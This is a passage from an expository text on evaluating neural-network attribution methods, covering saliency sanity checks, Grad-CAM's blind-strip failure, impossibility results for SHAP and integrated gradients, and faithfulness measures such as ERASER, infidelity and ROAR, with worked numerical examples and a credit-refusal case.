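In that test, the network had learned that the baboon never affects the label. Selvaraju and colleagues had instead used a network that could recognise both animals in a photograph, and guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for each. The two results suggest that guided backpropagation can reveal a region that the network ignores altogether, but can't reliably show which label a region supports.

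In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to how people use the test. Several of them helped to develop relevance propagation, one of the methods that tend to score badly on it. They show that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because noise drawn for one network doesn't resemble noise drawn for another. Raw gradients are noisy, so they score better than they should.

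Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers as trained for most of the procedure. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the lake affect the output, so an accurate map should leave it dark before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so an accurate map would not have changed completely.

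They also covered the highest-scoring regions of photographs with blurred patches and measured how much the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did better on this test than the gradient and integrated gradients. A method that fails the test with random weights may therefore still mark regions that the network depends on. This can happen because the outline of the main object is a good guess at what almost any competent classifier depends on.

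Binder and colleagues' points about intact layers don't apply to the X-ray example, in which every weight was random, but they do rule out using the similarity scores to rank methods. A map that stays the same while the network's output changes completely can't explain the change, at least for that kind of network and image. If a map does change, that shows only that it depends on the weights in some way, which would also be true of noise generated from the weights. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand.

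The result can also depend on the network's design. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) ran the tests on networks that find objects and draw boxes around them, and found larger differences between networks than between methods. Guided backpropagation changes only how gradients pass through ReLUs. It did well on a detector called EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method gives the same map as the plain gradient.

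Researchers still use the random-weights test, and its results remain hard to interpret. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of networks that recognise crop diseases, applied it to 40 images. Randomising only the classifier layer reduced the rank correlation with the original map to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Randomising the earlier layers as well reduced SmoothGrad's correlation to between 0.20 and 0.32. *FedXCrop* treats SmoothGrad's result as a partial failure and attributes much of the map to simple image structure. Another possibility, following Binder and colleagues' argument, is that the intact lower layers had already determined which regions could matter.

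Different measures of similarity between maps can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical image classifier that produces its own map along with each prediction. After full randomisation of the network's weights, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that they are proportional to each other. But the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9 per cent, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is almost always high for smooth maps without negative values.

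### Shifting the input

Randomizing a network's weights changes the network, so a good saliency map should change too. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran the opposite test, altering the input without affecting the predictions and checking whether the map stayed the same.

Their first network classified MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network with the same weights, which took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To cancel the shift exactly, they adjusted the constants that the first layer adds to its sums. For example, a neuron with a weight of 2 and a constant of 0 turns a pixel value of 0.8 into 1.6. After the shift, the pixel is −0.2 and the new constant is 2, so the result is still −0.4 + 2 = 1.6. The two networks therefore give the same output for every digit.

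The gradient stays at 2 in this example, but gradient times input changes from 1.6 to −0.4. In the experiment, the gradient and guided backpropagation each produced identical maps for the two networks. The maps from gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed between the networks.

Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks if the baseline was a black image, whatever number represented black. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard to every image and again adjusted the constants to cancel it. Even with this baseline, the checkerboard appeared in the maps, although it had no effect on any prediction.

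For integrated gradients, the problem is the baseline. After the first shift, 0 stands for white, so a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a white page. If the analyst also adds the checkerboard to the baseline, the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ don't change, so neither do the attributions. But this only helps an analyst who knows how the data was prepared and which values represent absence. Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails the one with random weights, so neither test can replace the other.

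More generally, people can deliberately alter a network's saliency maps while its predictions stay the same.

### Heat where the network cannot see

Grad-CAM, one of a family of heatmaps called class activation maps (CAMs), passes the tests with random weights and shuffled labels, yet it can highlight parts of a photograph that have no effect on the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, using a network that could not use part of the image.

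They started from VGG16, a widely used image classifier whose last convolutional layer produces grids of 14 by 14 cells. In the next layer, they fixed at zero all the weights attached to the bottom nine rows of cells. The remaining cells respond to overlapping areas of the photograph, so most of it could still affect the output. Only the bottom 54 of its 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent, could not affect the output at all.

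They then trained the network on ImageNet. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.0 per cent of test photographs, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same network without the restriction, so it was a realistic classifier. Researchers usually don't know what the correct map is, but here they knew part of it, because everything in the blind strip should score 0.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of images with one object in the blind strip and another of the same class above it. One set combined ImageNet photographs and the other came from an image generator. They measured the strength of the heatmap inside the strip as a percentage of its strength over the whole image. Strength is the square root of the sum of the squared heatmap values, so a uniformly bright map would score about 49%, although the strip covers only about 24% of the image.

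| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM's heat was weaker in the strip than elsewhere but far from zero. EigenCAM's was slightly stronger there than it would be in a uniform map. Of the eight methods tested, only HiResCAM showed no heat in the strip.

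The fault comes from the single weight that Grad-CAM gives each feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, one at the top of the image and one at the bottom, both with an activation of 1. The later layers multiply the top cell by 2 and the bottom one by 0, so the gradients are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 1 and gives both cells a score of 1. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives the correct scores, 2 and 0.

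Only some networks are vulnerable to this error. Many classifiers average each feature map into one number and pass the results through a single final layer. Every cell in a map then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. The error can occur in networks like VGG16, whose later layers can treat one part of the picture differently from another. The experiment proves that the error can occur, but it doesn't show how large the error usually is, because ordinary training rarely makes a network completely blind to a strip of the picture.

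### False summaries and incomplete ones

*Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) compares saliency methods and evaluation metrics experimentally. It concludes that existing evaluations don't compare the methods fairly or meaningfully, because each evaluation depends on its own assumptions. Published comparisons are therefore little help in choosing the best method. The paper also finds that the maps give too little information about a network's accuracy, the relationships between its classes, and the effect of modifying the image.

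A saliency map that gives false information is worse than one that gives too little. Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and the versions of relevance propagation that keep only positive contributions fail even to summarize why an image received one label and not another. Their maps can mark regions that matter to the network, but the layers that choose between labels may have almost no influence on the maps. Grad-CAM fails in a narrower case, when a network's later layers use some parts of the picture and ignore others.

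The evidence against the gradient and integrated gradients is weaker. Their scores are accurate but incomplete, and a map of them can still mislead if it leaves out their signs or uses a baseline that doesn't represent absence. The same is true of SmoothGrad, and *FedXCrop* gives a further reason for caution about how much of SmoothGrad's map comes from training.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME or Shapley values, but both use only the network's outputs, so they can't ignore the weights the way guided backpropagation does. By completeness, Shapley values add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, so at least one of them must change if new weights change that difference. Both methods still give incomplete explanations, as the lender's AND and OR models showed.

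## Can a user predict the network's behaviour from its attributions?

People usually read an attribution to predict the network's behaviour. A refused borrower whose debts get a score of −0.5 may assume that paying some of them off would help. A doctor who sees a high score for a shadow on the lung may expect a different output for a patient without the shadow. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such predictions can be no better than guesses when they are based on integrated gradients or SHAP, even though both methods' scores depend on what the network has learned and add up to a real difference in its output.

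### A negative score with a positive slope

A model with one feature, adapted from Bilodeau and colleagues, is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = 2x² − x

The input is x = 1. The baseline is either √0.75 or −√0.75 (about ±0.87), with equal probability. The model's output is about 0.63 at the first and 2.37 at the second, so the average baseline output is 1.5. The output at x = 1 is 2 − 1 = 1.

Since there is only one feature, completeness gives it the whole difference between these:

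φ = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

The slope of f is 4x − 1, which is +3 at x = 1. A user who thinks the score of −0.5 means the feature is holding the output down, and therefore lowers the feature, will make the output fall. The score is still correct, because the output is half a point below the baseline average, but that average is high mainly because of the model's output at −0.87, far from the input.

The straight line g(x) = 1.5 − 0.5x has the same output as f at x = 1 and the same average over the baseline, so any complete method gives both functions the same attribution.

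| Model | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 2x² − x | 0.72 | 1 | 1.32 | −0.5 | +3 |
| g(x) = 1.5 − 0.5x | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Someone who knows only the output and the attribution can't tell whether raising x would raise or lower the output. The model has only one feature, so this problem, unlike the one with the lender's AND and OR models, can't come from how features combine.

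### Prediction as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test, in which she chooses between two claims about how the model behaves near the input. The null hypothesis might be that a small rise in income would not raise the applicant's score, and the alternative that it would. A test is any rule for choosing between the claims based on the attributions, from "predict a rise if the attribution for income is above 0.1" to a complicated formula that uses the attributions of all the features.

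A test can go wrong in two ways, so it needs two measures of quality. Specificity is the probability that the test returns the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the test returns the alternative when it is true. Each is defined for the model in the class on which the test does worst.

Suppose a user ignores the attributions and picks the alternative with probability q. Her sensitivity is q and her specificity is 1 − q, so the two add up to 1 whatever q she chooses. A perfect test would score 1 on both, for a total of 2. The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any test based on it,

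specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No such test is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, if a test detects at least 90 per cent of real rises for every model, there are models with no rise for which it will report one at least about 90 per cent of the time.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include models that agree near the input but differ further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition, because a network with enough neurons can change its output in one region without changing it in another. Second, the baseline must give some weight to values outside the region in question, as a black image or an average applicant usually does.

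Two practical tasks fit this framework. In recourse, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the output. In spurious-feature detection, she wants to know whether the model responds to a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as the type of X-ray machine. The null hypothesis in this second task is that the output stays the same when that feature varies near the input. The theorem applies to both tasks because they concern the model's behaviour close to one case.

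### Why the theorem holds

The proof leaves the model alone near the input and changes it far away until the attribution takes any value one likes. The quadratic example shows how. Suppose we alter f only around −√0.75, where we raise its output by c. The output at x = 1 is still 1 and the slope there is still 3. But half of the baseline's weight is at −√0.75, so the average baseline output rises by c/2 and the attribution becomes

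φ = −0.5 − c/2

The attribution is +3 when c = −7 and −10 when c = 19. Nothing has changed near the input, so the right answer to the user's question is the same in both cases.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then linearity and completeness make the attribution for feature i equal to fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the baseline. We can therefore adjust each feature's attribution separately by changing its function at values away from the input.

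We can take one model for which the null hypothesis is true and another for which the alternative is true, and adjust both far from the input until they have identical attributions for every feature. A test uses only the attributions, so it must pick the alternative with the same probability, q, for both models. It is then right about the second model with probability q and about the first with probability 1 − q. Its worst-case sensitivity is at most q, and its worst-case specificity is at most 1 − q, so they add up to at most 1.

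Telling the user the model's output as well wouldn't help. Adding a constant to a model changes f(x) and the baseline average by the same amount, so we can make the two models' outputs at x match without changing their attributions. A better test can't help either, because its inputs would be the same for both models.

### Tests on trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, which might have a strange bump placed just where it spoils the attribution. It doesn't establish how often real networks behave like that, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and asked the recourse and spurious-feature questions for twenty test examples. Anyone with access to the network can find the right answer by changing the feature and running the network again, so the experiments didn't depend on opinions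 about what makes a good explanation.

They plotted the results as ROC curves. To draw one, a researcher uses a cut-off to turn the attribution into a yes-or-no answer, then moves the cut-off and records how the rate of correct detections changes with the rate of false alarms. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a useful method gives a curve well above it.

SHAP and integrated gradients, the two methods the theorem covers, often did little better than random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They did better in some tabular tests, but none of the five methods was reliable across both tabular data and images.

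These results address part of the critic's objection. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, not designed to defeat an explanation, so the failure isn't confined to contrived models. But the result of such an experiment depends on how large a change the question allows, and eight datasets can't show how often attributions mislead people in practice. A method that does badly on average could still work well for a particular lender's model, but the lender would have to test it on that model to find out.

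### When attributions do support predictions

The theorem doesn't cover gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients predict the effect of very small changes. In the quadratic example, the gradient is +3, which correctly predicts that a slight increase in x will raise the output. But it is difficult to know how small a change must be for the prediction to hold.

Consider a model that follows a straight line except for a tiny, rapid ripple:

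h(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

Suppose a network computes x + 0.01 · sin(1000x). Its output never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and +11. At a point where the slope is −9, a user relying on the gradient would expect raising x to reduce the output sharply. But raising x by 0.1 increases the output by about 0.1, because the gradient is accurate only over changes in x too small to matter.

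Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use rippled lines like this one to develop a more general result. They represent everything the user already knows about the model as a class of possible functions. Learning the model's output for one input rules out some of these functions, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative only if it leaves a less complex class of functions than the output alone does. They measure a class's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

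If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient is highly informative, because the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. If she knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient rules out many functions, but the remaining set is as complex as before, because a tiny local change can give any differentiable function the right gradient at the input while barely affecting it elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP, which is not informative when the model could be any decision tree but is informative when the tree is known to be shallow.

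What the user knows about the model can therefore matter as much as the attribution does. Suppose she is told that the slope of f never changes by more than 4 per unit of x. She can then predict from the gradient of 3 that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 0.3, with an error of at most ½ · 4 · 0.1² = 0.02. The actual rise is 0.32. If x rises by a whole unit, the error could be as large as 2, which makes the prediction much less useful. Similarly, if she knew that a model was linear, she could divide the attribution of −0.5 by 1, the distance between the input and the average baseline value, and get a slope of −0.5. This slope is correct for g but badly wrong for f, whose gradient at the input is 3.

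Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties or supply explanations that hold over a region around the input. Without either, they consider current local explanations meaningless for auditing and doubt they could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. They also conjecture that if a model has a useful local explanation for every input, it must already be simple. This is close to Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary.

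"Meaningless" is too strong for some uses. Their measure tests whether an explanation narrows down the function as a whole, and a user may need much less. The gradient of f correctly shows whether a slight increase would help, even if it reveals nothing about the rest of the curve. Trained networks are also a much narrower group than all differentiable functions, but developers can rarely say how much narrower, so a user who relies on a network's smoothness is usually making an unchecked assumption.

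### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a user who has stated exactly what she wants to know can often find out by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This simple approach can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. For the quadratic model, two extra runs, at 0.9 and 1.1, show which direction raises the output.

Most questions involve a range of changes rather than one or two, so the analyst samples many altered inputs from that range and compares the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough samples will give a reliable answer, and estimate that a model with ten features needs about 20,000 runs. That is practical for a lender whose model scores an applicant in a fraction of a millisecond, but much less so for a large network whose inputs are photographs with thousands of pixels.

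Many attribution methods already run the model on altered inputs, then average the results. Computing the Shapley values for the lender's OR model includes a run with the steady income alone. The model outputs 1, so the applicant could learn from this run that she didn't need the long residence. She can't learn that from the reported score of ½, so the individual outputs would have been more useful to her.

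To query a model directly, a user needs access to it, which a refused borrower seldom has. She also needs to know what to ask, and an attribution can help with that. An engineer who doesn't know what her classifier responds to might use a heatmap to choose which regions to cover first, then rely on the covering experiment for the answer. The user also needs realistic inputs, since raising an applicant's income while holding her tax payments fixed may show how the model treats a person who couldn't exist. Even with all of these, querying shows how outputs depend on inputs, not the internal steps.

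### Correlated features and equally accurate models

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the behaviour of one fixed model. But lenders and hospitals retrain their models, and a new model may be as accurate as the old one while relying on different features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ask whether a ranking of features by importance can still hold after such a change.

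Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. The two are strongly correlated, so a model can rely mainly on either one with little loss of accuracy. Small random differences in training may decide which. Caraker and colleagues want a ranking to have three properties:

- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
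- Complete: it decides the order of every pair of features.

"Complete" here means only that the ranking has no ties or gaps. It is unrelated to the rule that attributions must add up to a difference in output.

The proof starts with two possible models, one that gives income a higher attribution than the debt ratio and one that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking must keep that order for the second model, but a faithful one must reverse it, so no ranking can have all three properties.

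The assumption that such a pair of models exists is called the Rashomon property, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Caraker and colleagues wrote their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but the check can't establish that a particular bank's models have it. For that, Caraker and colleagues argue separately that if two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping their roles inside a model produces an equally accurate model with the attributions reversed.

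The wider framework uses 16 axioms and includes formulas for how lopsided the attributions become. One axiom is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often a model uses it. In tests on models built from decision trees, the ratio between the two varied by roughly 35 to 66 per cent around its average, depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues therefore treat the formulas as rough estimates, and the core theorem doesn't depend on them.

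Their experiments suggest that the Rashomon property is common. They trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of each tumour. Two of the measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order by SHAP value reversed 48 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. With 20 small neural networks, the order of this pair reversed 40 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent of all pairs reversed more than a tenth of the time. Sampling error in the SHAP values explains little of this, because only 11 per cent of pairs reversed that often when the calculation was repeated on one fixed network.

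A survey of 77 public datasets, again with tree-based models, found that 68 per cent had at least one pair of correlated features whose order reversed more than a tenth of the time. Some of the instability reported for the breast cancer trees came from changes in the test data rather than in the models. When Caraker and colleagues used the same test data throughout, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 per cent.

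A ranking is unstable only when two of its features are both correlated and similarly important. In loan data from the company Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a method with both completeness and linearity can leave the user unable to predict how a single model will behave. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe this as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Their own later impossibility result concerns rankings from different models. Every ranking may be right about its own model, and the rankings disagree because the models do, so a ranking that changes after retraining may reflect a real change. Caraker and colleagues accept this and say that their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP.

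Their remedy is to train many models, average the attributions and report a tie between features that can't be separated. The number of models needed can be large. The order of the tumour's perimeter and area still reversed about 30 per cent of the time with averages over 25 models. The reported rate for 50 models was zero, but there were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 was probably the same one. Their formula suggests that about 120 models would be needed to reduce the rate to 5 per cent.

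Whether it is appropriate to average attributions over several models depends on the question. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and 25 models, 43 per cent of refused applicants got a different main reason for refusal depending on which model the lender consulted. The average over all 25 gave everyone a stable reason. But a real lender uses one model to refuse an applicant, and United States rules require the lender to name the factors it actually considered. If that model relied on the applicant's income and the others mostly relied on her debt ratio, the average could give her the wrong reason. The average is more useful to a medical researcher who wants to know which measurements help to predict cancer, since she isn't interested in any particular model.

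## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers usually have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which features mattered to a network would not need to estimate them. Researchers instead alter the input or the training data and check whether the network's response fits the explanation. There are many such tests, and the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

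People can't reliably tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging it themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that anyone who understood the network well enough to judge an explanation wouldn't need one, so people's judgements measure only how plausible it seems. Comparing a heatmap with the evidence people consider correct has the same problem, because the network may have used other evidence, especially when it predicts the wrong label.

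An explanation that improves users' decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

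### Keeping words and deleting them

Two common tests apply to a rationale, which is a set of words that someone selects as the evidence for a model's output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define them as follows, where f(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text x, and R is the rationale:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

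A high comprehensiveness score is good because the model loses confidence without the selected words. For sufficiency, a low score is good, and 0 means the model is as confident with the selected words alone as with the whole text.

Suppose a model gives a film review a score of 0.9 for "negative". The review contains the words "dull" and "pointless", and either one alone keeps the score at 0.9. Removing both words lowers the score to 0.5. If the rationale is just "dull", its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is perfect. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the result we would expect for a word the model ignores.

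A second model might need both words to reach 0.9 and give 0.5 otherwise. The results for the two models are:

| Model | Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | "dull" | 0 | 0 |
| Either word is enough | both words | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both words are needed | "dull" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both words are needed | both words | 0 | 0.4 |

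These models combine the words in the same way that the lender's OR and AND functions combined income and length of residence. Together, the two measures distinguish the models, which equal attributions of ½ did not. Both measures are right about "dull" in the first model, because the word is enough to produce the output but the model can also produce it without the word.

A rationale containing the whole text would always have perfect sufficiency, so the test needs a limit on length. DeYoung and colleagues set the limit at the average length of the rationales that people marked. To test attribution scores, they also take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results.

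### Predicting changes in the score

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the selection of words, so they can't check whether the sizes of the attributions are right. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure that does:

infidelity = E[(Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a change the analyst subtracts from the input, and φᵢ is the attribution for feature i. The sum is the fall in the output predicted from the attributions, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. E is the average over many changes, drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses. Lower infidelity is better.

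In the first film model, write 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is deleted. Shapley values give each word 0.2, because the score falls by 0.4 in total when both words go. Compare these with an explanation that gives both words 0:

- If the analyst deletes one word at a time, the score never falls. The zeros predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while that of the Shapley values is 0.2² = 0.04.
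- If the analyst always deletes both words, the score falls by 0.4. The Shapley values predict this exactly, while the zeros have an infidelity of 0.4² = 0.16.

Which explanation is better depends on which changes to the input the analyst tries. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to single features, occlusion for deletions of one feature at a time, and Shapley values for deletions weighted as in Kernel SHAP. They also prove that if the only change is a jump from the input to the baseline, every complete method has zero infidelity.

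Yeh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an analyst can start from the changes she cares about and derive the best explanation for them. But it also makes a published infidelity score hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of changes used to compute it, since a developer can make almost any of these methods score best by testing it on the changes it was designed for.

Researchers also measure an explanation's sensitivity, which is how much it changes when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that is the same for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity.

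### Inputs unlike anything in training

When a review is missing words or a photograph has grey holes, a model's output may fall only because the input is unfamiliar. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to scrambling pixels.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network can lose when test images are altered to look unlike those it was trained on. A standard image classifier they trained on ImageNet was right 76.68 per cent of the time. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each test image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to label the pictures was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike its training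 images.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that using inputs unlike the training data undermines the explanations as well as the tests. People expect an importance score to reflect what a model has learned to treat as evidence, but a model has learned nothing about a blank symbol that never appeared in its training data. They add that training on such inputs would produce a different model. A developer can avoid the problem by including deletions in the original training, but this doesn't help with an existing network.

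Hooker and colleagues' solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain), accepts a change of model:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

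By this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad was also worse than random. Two variants of it did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

This result is weaker evidence against the basic methods than it seems. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which features matter to a model's accuracy, rather than to any particular prediction. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a new network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images. That amount is a property of the images, regardless of how the original network used them.

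Neighbouring pixels usually contain much the same information, so a new network can often make up for scattered deleted pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants blanked out whole objects, while the other methods spread their deletions more widely. A method could therefore do badly at ROAR even if it correctly marked the pixels the original network used. The treatment of signs may also matter, since squaring the basic methods' scores, which moves strongly negative pixels up the ranking, made them slightly better than random.

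### Planting the answer

Researchers can decide in advance which features will matter, so that they have a correct answer to check against. Hooker and colleagues did this on a small scale to check ROAR. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which contained information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then tested the worst ranking they could think of, which put the 12 uninformative features at the top.

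Hooker and colleagues deleted features in the order given by a bad ranking. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would have if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining had made the bad ranking look good.

The way the data were generated suggests another interpretation. All 16 features share a source of random noise, which is typically about ten times as large as the signal in the 4 informative ones. A linear model can use the other 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it. The fitted model then depends on those 12 features, although they reveal nothing about the label by themselves, and deleting them does damage its output. A retrained model can subtract the noise using the features that remain. The planted answer therefore correctly lists the features that carry information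 about the label, but it may not list all the features the fitted model used.

A more reliable way to test an explanation is to restrict what the network can use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a classifier that could not use the bottom strip of a photograph, and found that Grad-CAM highlighted the strip anyway. This is an error regardless of the choice of baseline or measure.

Such a key is only partial, because it shows which pixels should score 0 but not how to divide the credit among the rest. Even complete knowledge of a function may not settle how to divide it. We know everything about the lender's AND function, yet its gradient and its Shapley values differ because they correctly answer different questions. Planted answers can expose a method that credits something the network ignores, but they can't produce a single ranking of all methods.

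### The same explanations in opposite orders

Tests can conflict on ordinary models as well as in constructed examples. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of scoring words on seven text datasets. Attention weights, which some networks use to combine information from different words, had worse comprehensiveness than gradients on all seven datasets but better sufficiency on five. LIME came first on both measures for six of the datasets, so the tests don't conflict in every comparison.

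Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the order that another gives. Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing just one of them lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness they select the two features with the highest scores:

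| Attribution | Features selected | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The top one matches the effect of removing each feature separately, so its infidelity is 0 for those removals. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, which gives that attribution the worst sufficiency of the three.

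Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to the measures being based on different meanings of an explanation. Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict how much the output will change. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the selected features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to support it. A list of words or scores doesn't specify which of these meanings its author intended.

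Eight published measures of faithfulness can be written in a common form that shows how they differ. Each measure specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. On this view, the measures test different things, so it would be a mistake to average them or look for the most precise one. An evaluator should decide what people will take the explanation to mean in a particular setting, then choose a measure that tests whether that interpretation is correct.

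This convincingly explains the film review, where "dull" is enough to produce the output but isn't necessary for it. But it also lets a vendor pick whichever measure makes its product look best. The measure therefore has to be chosen based on the setting, before anyone sees the results.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. It withdrew that statement in 2025 along with much other guidance, but the underlying rules still apply.

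The example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later filed a patent application for. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would have approved. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal.

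A notice has to explain why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, and it should help her see where she fell short. Both purposes favour a reference profile based on someone who only just qualified. One of the methods suggested in the official commentary makes this comparison, using applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

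Faithfulness is harder to judge when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
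| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |

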